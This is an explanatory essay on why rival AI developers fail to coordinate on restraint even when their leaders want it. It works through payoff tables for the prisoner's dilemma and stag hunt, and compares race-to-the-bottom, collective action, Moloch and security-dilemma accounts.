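# Why competing developers fail to coordinate even when they want to

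## What makes a pressure structural rather than a matter of intent?

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete to build the most capable AI models, all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Any of these companies could, in theory, slow down tomorrow. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. These pressures are structural because the leaders' sincere wish to slow down does not remove them.

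A developer is a firm, laboratory or state project that builds a technology in competition with others. It shows restraint when it goes slower, or spends more on safety, than it would if it considered only its own position in the race. Developers coordinate when they adopt restraint together, either by agreement or by each responding to the others. They often fail to do this, and the problem is older than AI. Fishing fleets similarly empty lakes that every captain would like to keep full. One explanation for such failures is that the people involved are greedy, reckless or insincere. Another is that the situation leads to the failure, and that decent and competent people would do much the same in it.

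Specialists in AI take the second kind of explanation seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. As they report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), competition among developers or states tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 5. The experts put the chance that it leads to catastrophe within five years (more than a million deaths, for instance, or $100 billion in losses) at 16.6% if companies and governments carry on as they are. These figures are averaged opinions, not measured frequencies. The estimate fell to 10% or less when the experts imagined practical countermeasures in place, so the panel does not seem to have considered the danger from competition fixed.

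### The replacement test

A pressure is structural when it comes from the situation and would act on almost anyone in it. The situation includes the payoffs, what each developer knows about the others, the number of rivals and the money already spent. One way to check whether a pressure is structural is to imagine replacing the person who made the decision. Suppose a chief executive released a model before the safety team had finished its work, and someone kinder and more cautious had the same job, with the same investors, the same rivals and the same patchy knowledge of what those rivals are doing. If the replacement would release the model too, the situation explains the decision better than the chief executive's character does. If the replacement would wait, character was at least part of the reason for the early release.

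Evidence that a pressure is structural is always somewhat indirect, because nobody can rerun history with different people in the same positions. Experiments that assign strangers to positions at random come closest. Comparisons of real companies provide weaker evidence than they seem to, because the people who rise to the top of AI companies may resemble one another. If so, they would behave alike even if their positions put no pressure on them.

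The idea owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts then mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on a single person who could have prevented it, either the criminal or the careless engineer. They argued that in many situations, changing what one person does would barely change the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

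One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. On a prominent reading, Europe's railways contributed because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, yet they left defensive-minded governments with less room to wait. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.)

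Their other main example is closer to a development race. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

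The Uber case is good evidence that the pressure existed but weaker evidence that it was irresistible, since one stubborn engineer who insisted on keeping the emergency braking enabled might have saved a life. Most real disasters mix incentives with some incompetence or bad faith, so the replacement test shows how structural a pressure was rather than giving a yes or no.

The replacement test is about whether a better-meaning person in the same position would act differently, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point is about whether acting differently would make anyone safer. If a developer stops on principle while four rivals carry on at full speed, its conduct has changed, but the danger may hardly have decreased.

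*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, includes the point about results in its definition of structural risks. These are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. No single agent is at fault, and the main drivers are things like incentives and culture. The paper sets such risks aside because a single AI developer can do little about them, since they often require new norms or institutions.

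A pressure is structural if one developer changing its behaviour would make little difference to the outcome, even though the outcome could change completely if every developer changed at once. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Different people lead at different times, with little effect on where the group ends up. To keep one particular friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes that tend to run their course whoever carries out the steps. He counts AI companies' erosion of safety standards among them, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind. In a forum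 comment on the concept, tkgilbert explained "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, saying that the structure of the market explains the result better than the particular firms in it.

A label like this does not explain much by itself. The friends can stop on the pavement and talk, so why don't the leaders of rival companies strike a bargain, if they can all see where they are heading and none of them likes it? A structural account has to identify what prevents a bargain, and writing the situation down as a game helps with that.

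### Why racing pays in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers measure how well each developer does, counting profit, influence and its share of the harm from any disaster. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
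| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that racing dominates restraint. The table is symmetrical, so B reasons identically. Both race and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had restrained.

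This is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The joint race is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. If one switched to restraint by itself, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, since either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking it. The leaders can talk and sincerely promise each other restraint, but unless something enforces the promise or changes the payoffs, each still does better by racing.

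Only the order of the four numbers matters, so both sides would still race if the payoffs were 100, 12, 11 and 2 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The argument does assume that the developers meet only once, have no way to enforce an agreement, and actually face payoffs in that order. Each of these assumptions can be disputed in the case of AI.

The same pattern occurs well outside AI companies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social dilemma" for any situation in which selfish incentives work against the collective good. It defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This definition covers the bottom right cell of the table, and it means two developers can be in conflict without being hostile to each other.

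### Three kinds of good intent

People often say that developers race "regardless of intent". How true this is depends on which good intention they have in mind.

The most modest kind of good intent is a preference for joint restraint over a joint race. Both developers in the table already have this preference, since each would rather have 3 than 1, but it doesn't affect what they do because neither can choose between those two cells on its own. If A got a new chief executive who wanted a general slowdown more strongly, joint restraint might be worth 4 to A instead of 3, but racing against a restrained rival would still bring 5. The structural claim is strongest for this kind of good intent.

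It is also the kind that public statements most often express, because wishes for restraint tend to come with a condition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as saying that his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a similar plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed unilaterally to one step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the rate of AI progress belong to the later steps, which depend on other companies and then on other governments. Such conditions need not be insincere, since someone can prefer 3 to 1 and still be unwilling to accept 0.

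Caring about what others lose is a more demanding kind of good intent, and it can change the choice if it is strong enough. Suppose A adds some fraction of B's result to its own. If the fraction is one half, racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 to A (5 plus half of 0) and joint restraint is worth 4.5 (3 plus half of 3), so A still races. Restraint becomes the better choice whatever B does once the fraction exceeds two-thirds, while racing remains better whatever B does if the fraction is below a quarter. Some experiments support the general idea. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which software agents that disliked unequal outcomes cooperated better in social dilemmas, but those were simple agents in simple games, so the results are weak evidence about company boards.

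Concern for the public is harder to put into the table than concern for the rival, because it can pull in either direction. A developer that fears for the public has a reason to slow down, but if it also believes its rivals are less careful, it has a reason to stay ahead of them. Amodei says Anthropic has grappled with this from its beginning, because building too fast is reckless, while not building may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. So a replacement who cares more about other people might race less or just as hard.

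Another kind of intent is the willingness to hold back alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, in effect demanded this in September 2026 when, as Berkowitz reports, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The phrase "regardless of intent" is weakest here, because a leader who will accept a payoff of 0 rather than race does behave differently in the same position. To insist that such a leader would have raced anyway is to deny that people can act on principle.

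When A stops alone, B gets a payoff of 5 and keeps going. How much this reduces the overall risk depends on how much of it came from A. If there are only two developers and they are about equally dangerous, one of them stopping might remove about half of the risk, provided the other doesn't speed up. With ten, it would be closer to a tenth. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's suggestion that the risk stays much the same is therefore more plausible when there are many developers than when there are two.

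In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published two months later, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the odds of disaster are not fixed. His examples are mostly measures such as safeguards, testing and careful training, where a developer can do a lot without anyone else's consent. One person's choice is less likely to affect the pace of a whole field.

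### From the dilemma to the forces behind it

A race can be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each developer does best to show restraint if it expects the other to, and to race only if it doesn't. Preferring joint restraint can then be enough to achieve it, as long as each developer is confident that the other will also act on that preference.

Developers' circumstances determine which strategic game they are in and how hard it is to escape. In related work on AI agents, Hammond and colleagues argue that poor information, selection and the difficulty of making believable commitments can each undermine cooperation, largely regardless of exactly what each party wants. Four forces matter most for developers.

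- Doubt about rivals: a developer that would gladly hold back if the others did cannot be sure that they will.
- Prizes for being first: the more the winner stands to gain, the more it costs to spend an extra month on safety.
- Selection: faster developers may grow while careful ones shrink, so that the field becomes less careful without anyone changing their mind.
- Momentum: as a technology absorbs money, careers and equipment, stopping or redirecting it becomes harder.

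## How do race-to-the-bottom, collective action and Moloch accounts differ?

Writers on AI competition borrow several older ideas and often use them interchangeably. In a race to the bottom, rivals lower a standard step by step, each responding to the others. In a collective action problem, a group fails to secure a shared benefit because each member gains by leaving others to provide it. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gave the more recent name "Moloch" to competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value for an advantage that disappears once their rivals do the same.

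These accounts lead to different remedies, so it matters which one fits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates race dynamics, which push developers to release systems before adequate testing, from coordination failures, which stop people acting together even when everyone agrees about the problem. The accounts can be compared by asking what the actors want, what pushes them, whether adding one well-meaning actor would help, and what remedy follows.

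### States competing for companies

In the United States, a company can take its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any state, wherever it does business. In *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Florida tax that rose with the number of shops in a chain. Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, recounted how states had once limited the size and powers of corporations and then gave up the limits. The leading industrial states gave them up because they thought the limits were futile, not because they thought them bad. A company that disliked the limits could get its charter from a smaller state that wanted the fees. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had proposed this theory a year earlier, according to Wikipedia's *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*.

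In an invented example, two states each require ten protections for shareholders and split 1,000 companies evenly, at $100 a charter, so each collects $50,000. If one state drops a protection, all the companies move there and its income doubles. The other state then drops one too, and both are back at $50,000 with nine protections. If each state values a protection at $20,000, dropping the next one always looks worthwhile because it gains or recovers $50,000, so the states continue until no protections are left. Each state ends up with the income it started with and has lost protections it valued at $200,000.

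State laws are public, so each state in this race can see what its rivals are doing and react to it. The race does not depend on doubt about rivals, so greater openness would not stop it and might speed it up.

New Jersey dominated the charter business until 1913, when it tried to leave the race by tightening its company law under Governor Woodrow Wilson. Companies took their charters to Delaware instead. William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race for the bottom. He proposed federal minimum standards, which no company could escape by moving to another state. Ralph Winter, another law professor, objected a few years later that investors pay less for shares in a company whose charter lets managers cheat them. If so, states might do better by offering good law than lax law. Legal scholars still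 argue about which of these pressures is stronger.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel collected cases in which trade and competition raised standards, and named the pattern the "California effect". California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers couldn't ignore such a large market, and once they had learned to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. Congress later moved the national limits towards California's.

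The two cases differ in whether a company can escape the rule and keep its customers. A company with a Delaware charter can still sell in New York, but a carmaker that refuses to meet California's limits cannot sell new cars in California. This is why New Jersey can achieve little by acting alone, while California can achieve a great deal.

Vogel's evidence is mostly about rules for products in big, rich markets whose voters wanted those rules, and it is weaker for rules about how companies make things. The comparison is therefore limited for AI, because some of the risks arise while a developer is still training and testing a model, before selling it. A safety rule for models sold in a large market might spread as California's did, but a rule about training could lead developers to train elsewhere. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practice, relies on similar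 upward pressure on standards.

### A thousand fish farms and five developers

The economist Mancur Olson disputed a different assumption in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Each member of a large group bears the full burden of its own contribution, gets only a small share of the benefit, and enjoys whatever the others provide whether it contributes or not.

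Alexander gives the example of a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then one farmer, Steve, switches his filter off and earns $999, while everyone else earns $699. Others copy him, and once 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600 and the farmers who still filter earn $300. Steve then proposes a pact to use the filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999, and the others start switching off their filters again.

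A farmer gains $299 by switching off the filter, no matter how many others have done the same. This is the prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Unlike the states, the farmers have a reason to lower their standards even if nobody else has, although seeing Steve's profits may lead them to do it sooner.

A farmer who keeps filtering on principle ends up $299 worse off, but each of the other 999 farms gains a dollar. New Jersey's rules did no similar good, because companies that moved to Delaware no longer had to follow them.

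*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can triumph if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%. In the lake example, that much concern for others is not enough. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own would value the filter at about $51, but it costs $300. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at roughly 30 cents for the filter to be worth its cost to him.

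Whether a selfish owner runs a filter also depends on the number of farms. Suppose one farm's waste does $1,000 of damage a month, however many farms there are, and they all share it equally. With three farms, a filter saves its owner $333 and pays for itself. With four it saves $250, and with five $200, so a selfish owner leaves it off. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the benefit alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices a missing contribution. Between these are groups whose members can't profitably act alone but are few enough to notice who is contributing. Olson thought such a group might secure the benefit, but only with some organisation.

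Four or five leading AI developers seem to be in this in-between position. The same arithmetic applies, except that extra rivals reduce only the part of the risk that a developer's restraint removes, not its own loss in a catastrophe. Whether restraint is worthwhile then depends on how much the developer gives up by slowing down, which could be an enormous amount for a firm near the front.

Having fewer participants does make a remedy cheaper. Olson's remedy was "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a particular member contributes. Medical associations, for example, offered journals and help with malpractice suits only to members, while doctors who didn't join could still benefit from the associations' lobbying. In the lake example, a penalty of a little over $100 per farm is enough to keep five farms filtering, whereas a thousand farms would need a penalty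 of about $299 each. For AI developers, similar incentives might be government contracts or insurance that only careful developers can get.

Olson was less hopeful about firms that sell in the same market. A union welcomes new members because they share the cost of its work, but when firms agree to hold back, a single holdout can take the business the others give up. Such an agreement usually needs every firm, so the last one to join can demand a lot in return. A small group of AI developers could watch one another more easily than a thousand fish farmers could, but one developer's refusal would also do more damage than one farmer's.

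The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known example of the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herders who share a pasture keep adding animals because each herder gets all the profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience, partly because he expected people without a conscience to outcompete people with one. He favoured private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

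Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases in which users had looked after a commons for generations without handing it to private owners or the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, which anyone could check by counting cows. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people had cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments left users free to organise, and larger systems had rules in layers.

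Ostrom's cases show that a shared resource need not be ruined, but she identified conditions for success that many commons lack. The leading AI developers meet a few of them, since there are not many of these companies and they deal with one another year after year. But nobody controls who may join the race, and a rival's training runs are much harder to monitor than the number of cows on a pasture. Starting with small penalties and increasing them over time also makes sense only if a first offence does limited damage, which is a reasonable assumption for an extra cow but might be badly wrong for a very powerful AI system.

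### Moloch and the limits on it

Alexander's essay takes its title from a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He asks who keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. He draws one principle from fourteen examples, which range from arms races to scientific publishing. In a competition for some goal, competitors get a chance to do better by giving up another value. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone has about the same relative position as before but is worse off.

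Olson's account does not include this dying out. In one of Alexander's examples, rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. Once the island is crowded, a sect that gives up art to scrounge for food survives slightly better in each generation, until no artists are left. No rat has to change its mind. If a well-meaning rat revives art, the revival doesn't last, because that rat's descendants die out too. The principled fish farmer, by comparison, earns less but may stay in business.

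Not all of Alexander's examples work this way. He also imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. Nobody gains from the shocks, so if all the citizens agreed to stop at once, no one would have a reason to start again. Their agreement would hold without enforcement, unlike the fish farmers' pact, which Mike breaks. The main weakness of "Moloch" as an explanation is that it covers both situations, and someone who wants to help needs to know which one they are in.

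Alexander himself lists four things that hold the process back.

- Spare resources: while there is more than enough to go round, people can afford art, leisure and kindness without being driven out.
- Physical limits: cruelty and exhaustion stop paying at some point, because workers who never eat or sleep produce little.
- Competition for things people want: a coffee plantation cannot let quality fall too far, or customers will stop buying.
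- Coordination: governments, professions, friendships and social codes can all change what pays.

He trusts only coordination to last, because he expects technology to wear away the other restraints. For instance, a robot picker that needs no wages removes the plantation's reason to treat its workers decently. Coordination also carries a risk, since anyone strong enough to end every harmful competition could become a tyrant. He ends the essay hoping that a superintelligent AI with human values might keep competition in check. This is an awkward remedy for an AI race, because such a system is among the things developers are racing to build.

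Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) replies that the world mostly doesn't work like this. Poisons don't keep getting into the coffee, most armies take a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Mowshowitz traces the pessimism to an instinct that anyone who refuses to make some sacrifice for an advantage will lose to someone who makes it. That would be right under perfect competition, where many sellers offer identical goods, enter and leave the market freely, and earn nothing above their costs. Real markets nearly always leave firms some slack, which they can use for things other than winning.

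Several of these counterexamples are cases of successful coordination, which Alexander had allowed for. The two writers disagree more about how often the mechanism runs to completion than about the mechanism itself. Zvi also makes an exception for very strong AI, because he doesn't expect the usual defences to work against it.

AI is built by a handful of companies with different products and rich backers, which is far from perfect competition and a reason to expect some room for safety. But the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, describes a harsher situation, which Zvi calls "super-perfect" competition. Firms pay heavily to enter a market because they expect large profits later, and when too many do so, they can neither break even nor easily leave. His examples are ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines. Even a few AI developers could end up in this position if each had spent billions hoping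 to dominate the market and their products turned out to be much alike. Zvi adds that people who expect ruthless competition may behave ruthlessly themselves and so help create it.

### Can one framework hold all the cases?

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to bring cases like these together. The working paper, first posted in 2025 and corrected in November 2026, covers overgrazing, arms races, bank runs, climate change, long working hours and AI. Dasdan calls a situation a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

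1. Several independent actors make their own choices, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each actor chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
3. Seeking the advantage pays each actor more, whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Enforcement is difficult, for example because no authority exists, monitoring is poor, or nobody can make a believable promise.

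The third and fourth conditions are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan proves that, in a game played once, these two conditions are enough to make universal racing the only equilibrium, however many players there are. If the actors are identical, both conditions must also be met wherever racing is the only equilibrium and everyone would prefer joint restraint. Earlier versions of the paper included the persistence of the bad outcome in the theorem, but Dasdan now treats it as a hypothesis because actors who deal with one another repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint.

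When the actors are not identical, both can end up racing even if one of them would prefer mutual restraint. In one of Dasdan's examples, two players get 3 each if both show restraint and 1 each if both race, and a player that shows restraint alone gets 0. Racing against a restrained rival gets a bold player 4 but a cautious player only 2, so the cautious player would answer restraint with restraint. But the bold player does better by racing whatever the other does, and the cautious player, who knows this, races as well to get 1 rather than 0.

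Putting one cautious, well-meaning developer into a prisoner's dilemma may change nothing, even if that developer knows exactly what its bold rival will do. If the rival is cautious too, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium.

Two cautious players, though, are in a stag hunt. The third condition no longer holds, but they may still race if neither trusts the other. Failures caused only by doubt about others therefore fall outside Dasdan's definition, although they can do just as much harm. Dasdan acknowledges this for one version of the arms race and for bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money only because they expect others to. AI may be another such case. Dasdan argues informally that racing is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, but does not establish this in general, and allows that the developers' problem may be one of assurance.

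The paper also grades ten cases on five dimensions and combines the grades into a "Tragedy Index". AI scores 3,981, while climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry each score 1,000. The grades are Dasdan's own judgements, and each grade counts for ten times the one below, so the fourfold gap reflects an average difference of about half a grade. Bank runs score this high despite failing the third condition because the index uses a looser measure of the incentive to race. For AI, Dasdan counts universities, states and open-source groups as participants, as well as the leading laboratories. If only a few leading firms counted, AI would get the lowest grade for number of actors and its score would fall to about 1,600.

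The structural account of developers' races is broader than Dasdan's definition because it includes doubt and momentum, and more specific than Moloch because it requires identifying the force at work in each case. The remedy depends on that force. Better monitoring could be enough for two developers who distrust each other, but it would not by itself stop a developer that gains from racing even when others can see it.

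| Account | What the actors want | What pushes them | Does one well-meaning actor help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Business that can easily go elsewhere | A rival's lower standard | Rarely, unless it controls a market too big to leave | A common minimum, or rules that apply wherever the product sells |
| Collective action | A shared benefit, preferably at someone else's expense | Paying the full cost for a small share of the benefit | A little, and more in a very small group | Monitoring, with rewards or penalties for each member |
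| Moloch | Many things besides winning | The elimination of those who refuse to sacrifice them | Not for long, if competition is intense | Coordination strong enough to change what pays |
| Structural account | Restraint, often on condition that rivals show it too | Doubt, prizes for being first, selection and momentum | It depends on how many rivals there are and whether they would respond in kind | Whatever weakens the force at work, such as monitoring for doubt or smaller prizes for winning |

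## Why can developers who all want restraint still race?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so we can expect both to race. But developers can also race when each would rather hold back, provided the other does too. Doubt about the rival can be enough to make both race. Both may also speed up for the sake of safety if each is convinced that it is the more careful developer.

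### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose two developers choose between restraint and racing as before, but with different payoffs.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B restrains, A gets 10 by restraining and only 8 by racing, perhaps because A also has to live with whatever a hurried project produces. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does best to copy B. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, but both developers prefer joint restraint. This is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave and catch a hare.

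A has to choose before it knows what B will do. If p is the chance that B restrains, restraint is worth 10p to A on average, and racing is worth 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p. A does better by restraining only if p is more than 5/7, about 71%. If A put the chance at 65%, restraint would be worth 6.5 and racing 6.95, so A would race even though it thought B would probably restrain.

With more rivals, A needs to trust each of them more. Suppose there are five developers and a single racer spoils the result for everyone who restrains. A now needs a 71% chance that all four of the others restrain. If they choose independently, each must be about 92% likely to restrain, because 0.92^4 is about 0.72. Brian Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt* likewise treats hunts with many people as harder than hunts with two. Assuming independence is too strict, though, because developers read the same news and watch one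 another. If the other four always acted alike, each would need to be only 71% likely to restrain.

Whether AI developers are in a stag hunt depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligent AI, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both race if they think a catastrophe would do them little harm compared with the value of winning, and both pause if they think the harm would be far greater. One region in between, which the paper calls "Trust", is a stag hunt: each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but is afraid of pausing alone.

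Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters from researchers and polls of the public. This evidence is indirect because the model depends on what governments believe.

### How small doubts can spread

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare two equilibria by how risky they are. For each equilibrium, they multiply the losses the two players would each suffer by abandoning it alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is "risk dominant". In the stag hunt above, a developer that abandons joint restraint alone loses 2, which gives a product of 4. A developer that abandons the joint race alone loses 5, which gives 25. The joint race is risk dominant, even though joint restraint gives each developer twice the payoff. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is also the one with the higher average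 payoff when the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. Here racing averages 6.5 and restraint 5.

Risk dominance alone does not predict what players will do, but *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant choice if each player sees the payoffs with a small private error.

An invented version of the stag hunt illustrates this. Suppose two developers don't know the payoff from racing alone and have no reason to think any value more likely than another. The true payoff is 8, and each developer gets a private estimate of it that may be off by up to 0.1.

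1. A developer whose estimate is above 10 races whatever it expects from its rival, because racing alone looks better than joint restraint.
2. A developer whose estimate is just below 10 thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 10 and that the rival will race. At even odds, racing is worth about 7.5 and restraint 5, so it races too.
3. A developer with a slightly lower estimate can work this out. It also faces nearly even odds of meeting a racer, so it races.
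4. The reasoning continues down to an estimate of 5, where racing and restraint are worth the same at even odds.

Both developers have estimates close to 8, so both race. Yet each is certain that the true figure is below 10, which means that joint restraint is best for both, and each is certain that the other knows this. Making the errors smaller does not help, because it only adds more steps to the chain.

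Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, applied the idea to countries that are not quite sure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Under their assumptions, which include that racing is not too risky, neither country ever cooperates. Each may be certain that both are trustworthy and that the other is certain too, but doubt at some later step ("does it know that I know that it knows?") is enough to prevent cooperation. They offer this as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions, which seems reasonable because few executives reason through dozens of such steps. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as if they did.

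The theory is also less definite for larger groups. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*. They found that tiny errors still leave only one outcome, but that the outcome can depend on exactly what the errors are like. With five developers, small doubts might therefore leave only one outcome, but it would not necessarily be a race.

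Doubts about a rival's character can spread in a similar way. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) considered leaders who vary in how ready they are to arm. If 2% of leaders would race no matter what, and another 3% are nervous enough to race when there is a 2% chance that the rival will, the chance of meeting a racer is 5%. Leaders who would race at 5% then join in, and so on. If there are enough leaders at each level of nervousness to keep the chain going, everybody races, although nearly all of them would have preferred that nobody did. If there is a gap, the chain stops there. In an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, states were either greedy or peaceful with nothing in between, and a few greedy ones did not set off a race.

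### The security dilemma

International relations scholars knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so it was a threat to them whatever Britain intended.

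A careful AI developer can be in the same position. If it speeds up to keep a careless rival from getting ahead, the rival sees only a competitor speeding up.

Jervis used the stag hunt to show how people with a common goal can fail to reach it. A hunter may suspect that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the group. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others now expect the suspicious hunter to leave. Leaders of states and companies also cannot bind their successors, and a chief executive who sincerely promises restraint may be out of the job within a year.

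Sometimes people do not even consider joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concluded in favour of building and never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish three kinds of doubt that discussions of arms races tend to treat as one. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. Misperception is seeing its actions inaccurately, as when a developer mistakes a rival's routine experiment for an attempt to pull ahead. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you.

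Mistrust on one side is enough to start a race. Suppose A thinks B may be the kind of developer that always races. With the payoffs in the stag hunt above, A should race if it thinks the chance of this is above 2/7, about 29%, even if it is sure that B would otherwise restrain. If B knows about A's suspicion, B has to race too, even if it trusts A completely.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. One reason for caution in applying these games to AI is that developers decide again every few months, and learn something about one another in between, rather than making a single, blind choice. Jervis's own analysis allows for this, since a state that can survive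 being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on its first suspicion.

### When each developer thinks it is the careful one

Sincere developers can also end up racing when doubt plays no part. Suppose A and B care only about avoiding a disaster, and each believes it is more careful than the other. A thinks the risk of disaster is 10% if A wins after showing restraint and 15% if A wins after racing. It thinks the risk is 30% if B wins after showing restraint and 35% if B wins after racing. If both race or both show restraint, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance.

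| What they do | How A works out the risk | A's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 50% of 10%, plus 50% of 30% | 20% |
| Only A races | 80% of 15%, plus 20% of 30% | 18% |
| Both race | 50% of 15%, plus 50% of 35% | 25% |
| Only B races | 20% of 10%, plus 80% of 35% | 30% |

If B holds back, A can lower the risk from 20% to 18% by racing. If B races, A can lower it from 30% to 25% by racing. So A races in either case. B's opinion of itself is as good as A's opinion of itself, and its opinion of A is as bad as A's opinion of B, so B also races. By its own estimate, each then faces a 25% risk, instead of the 20% it would have faced if both had held back.

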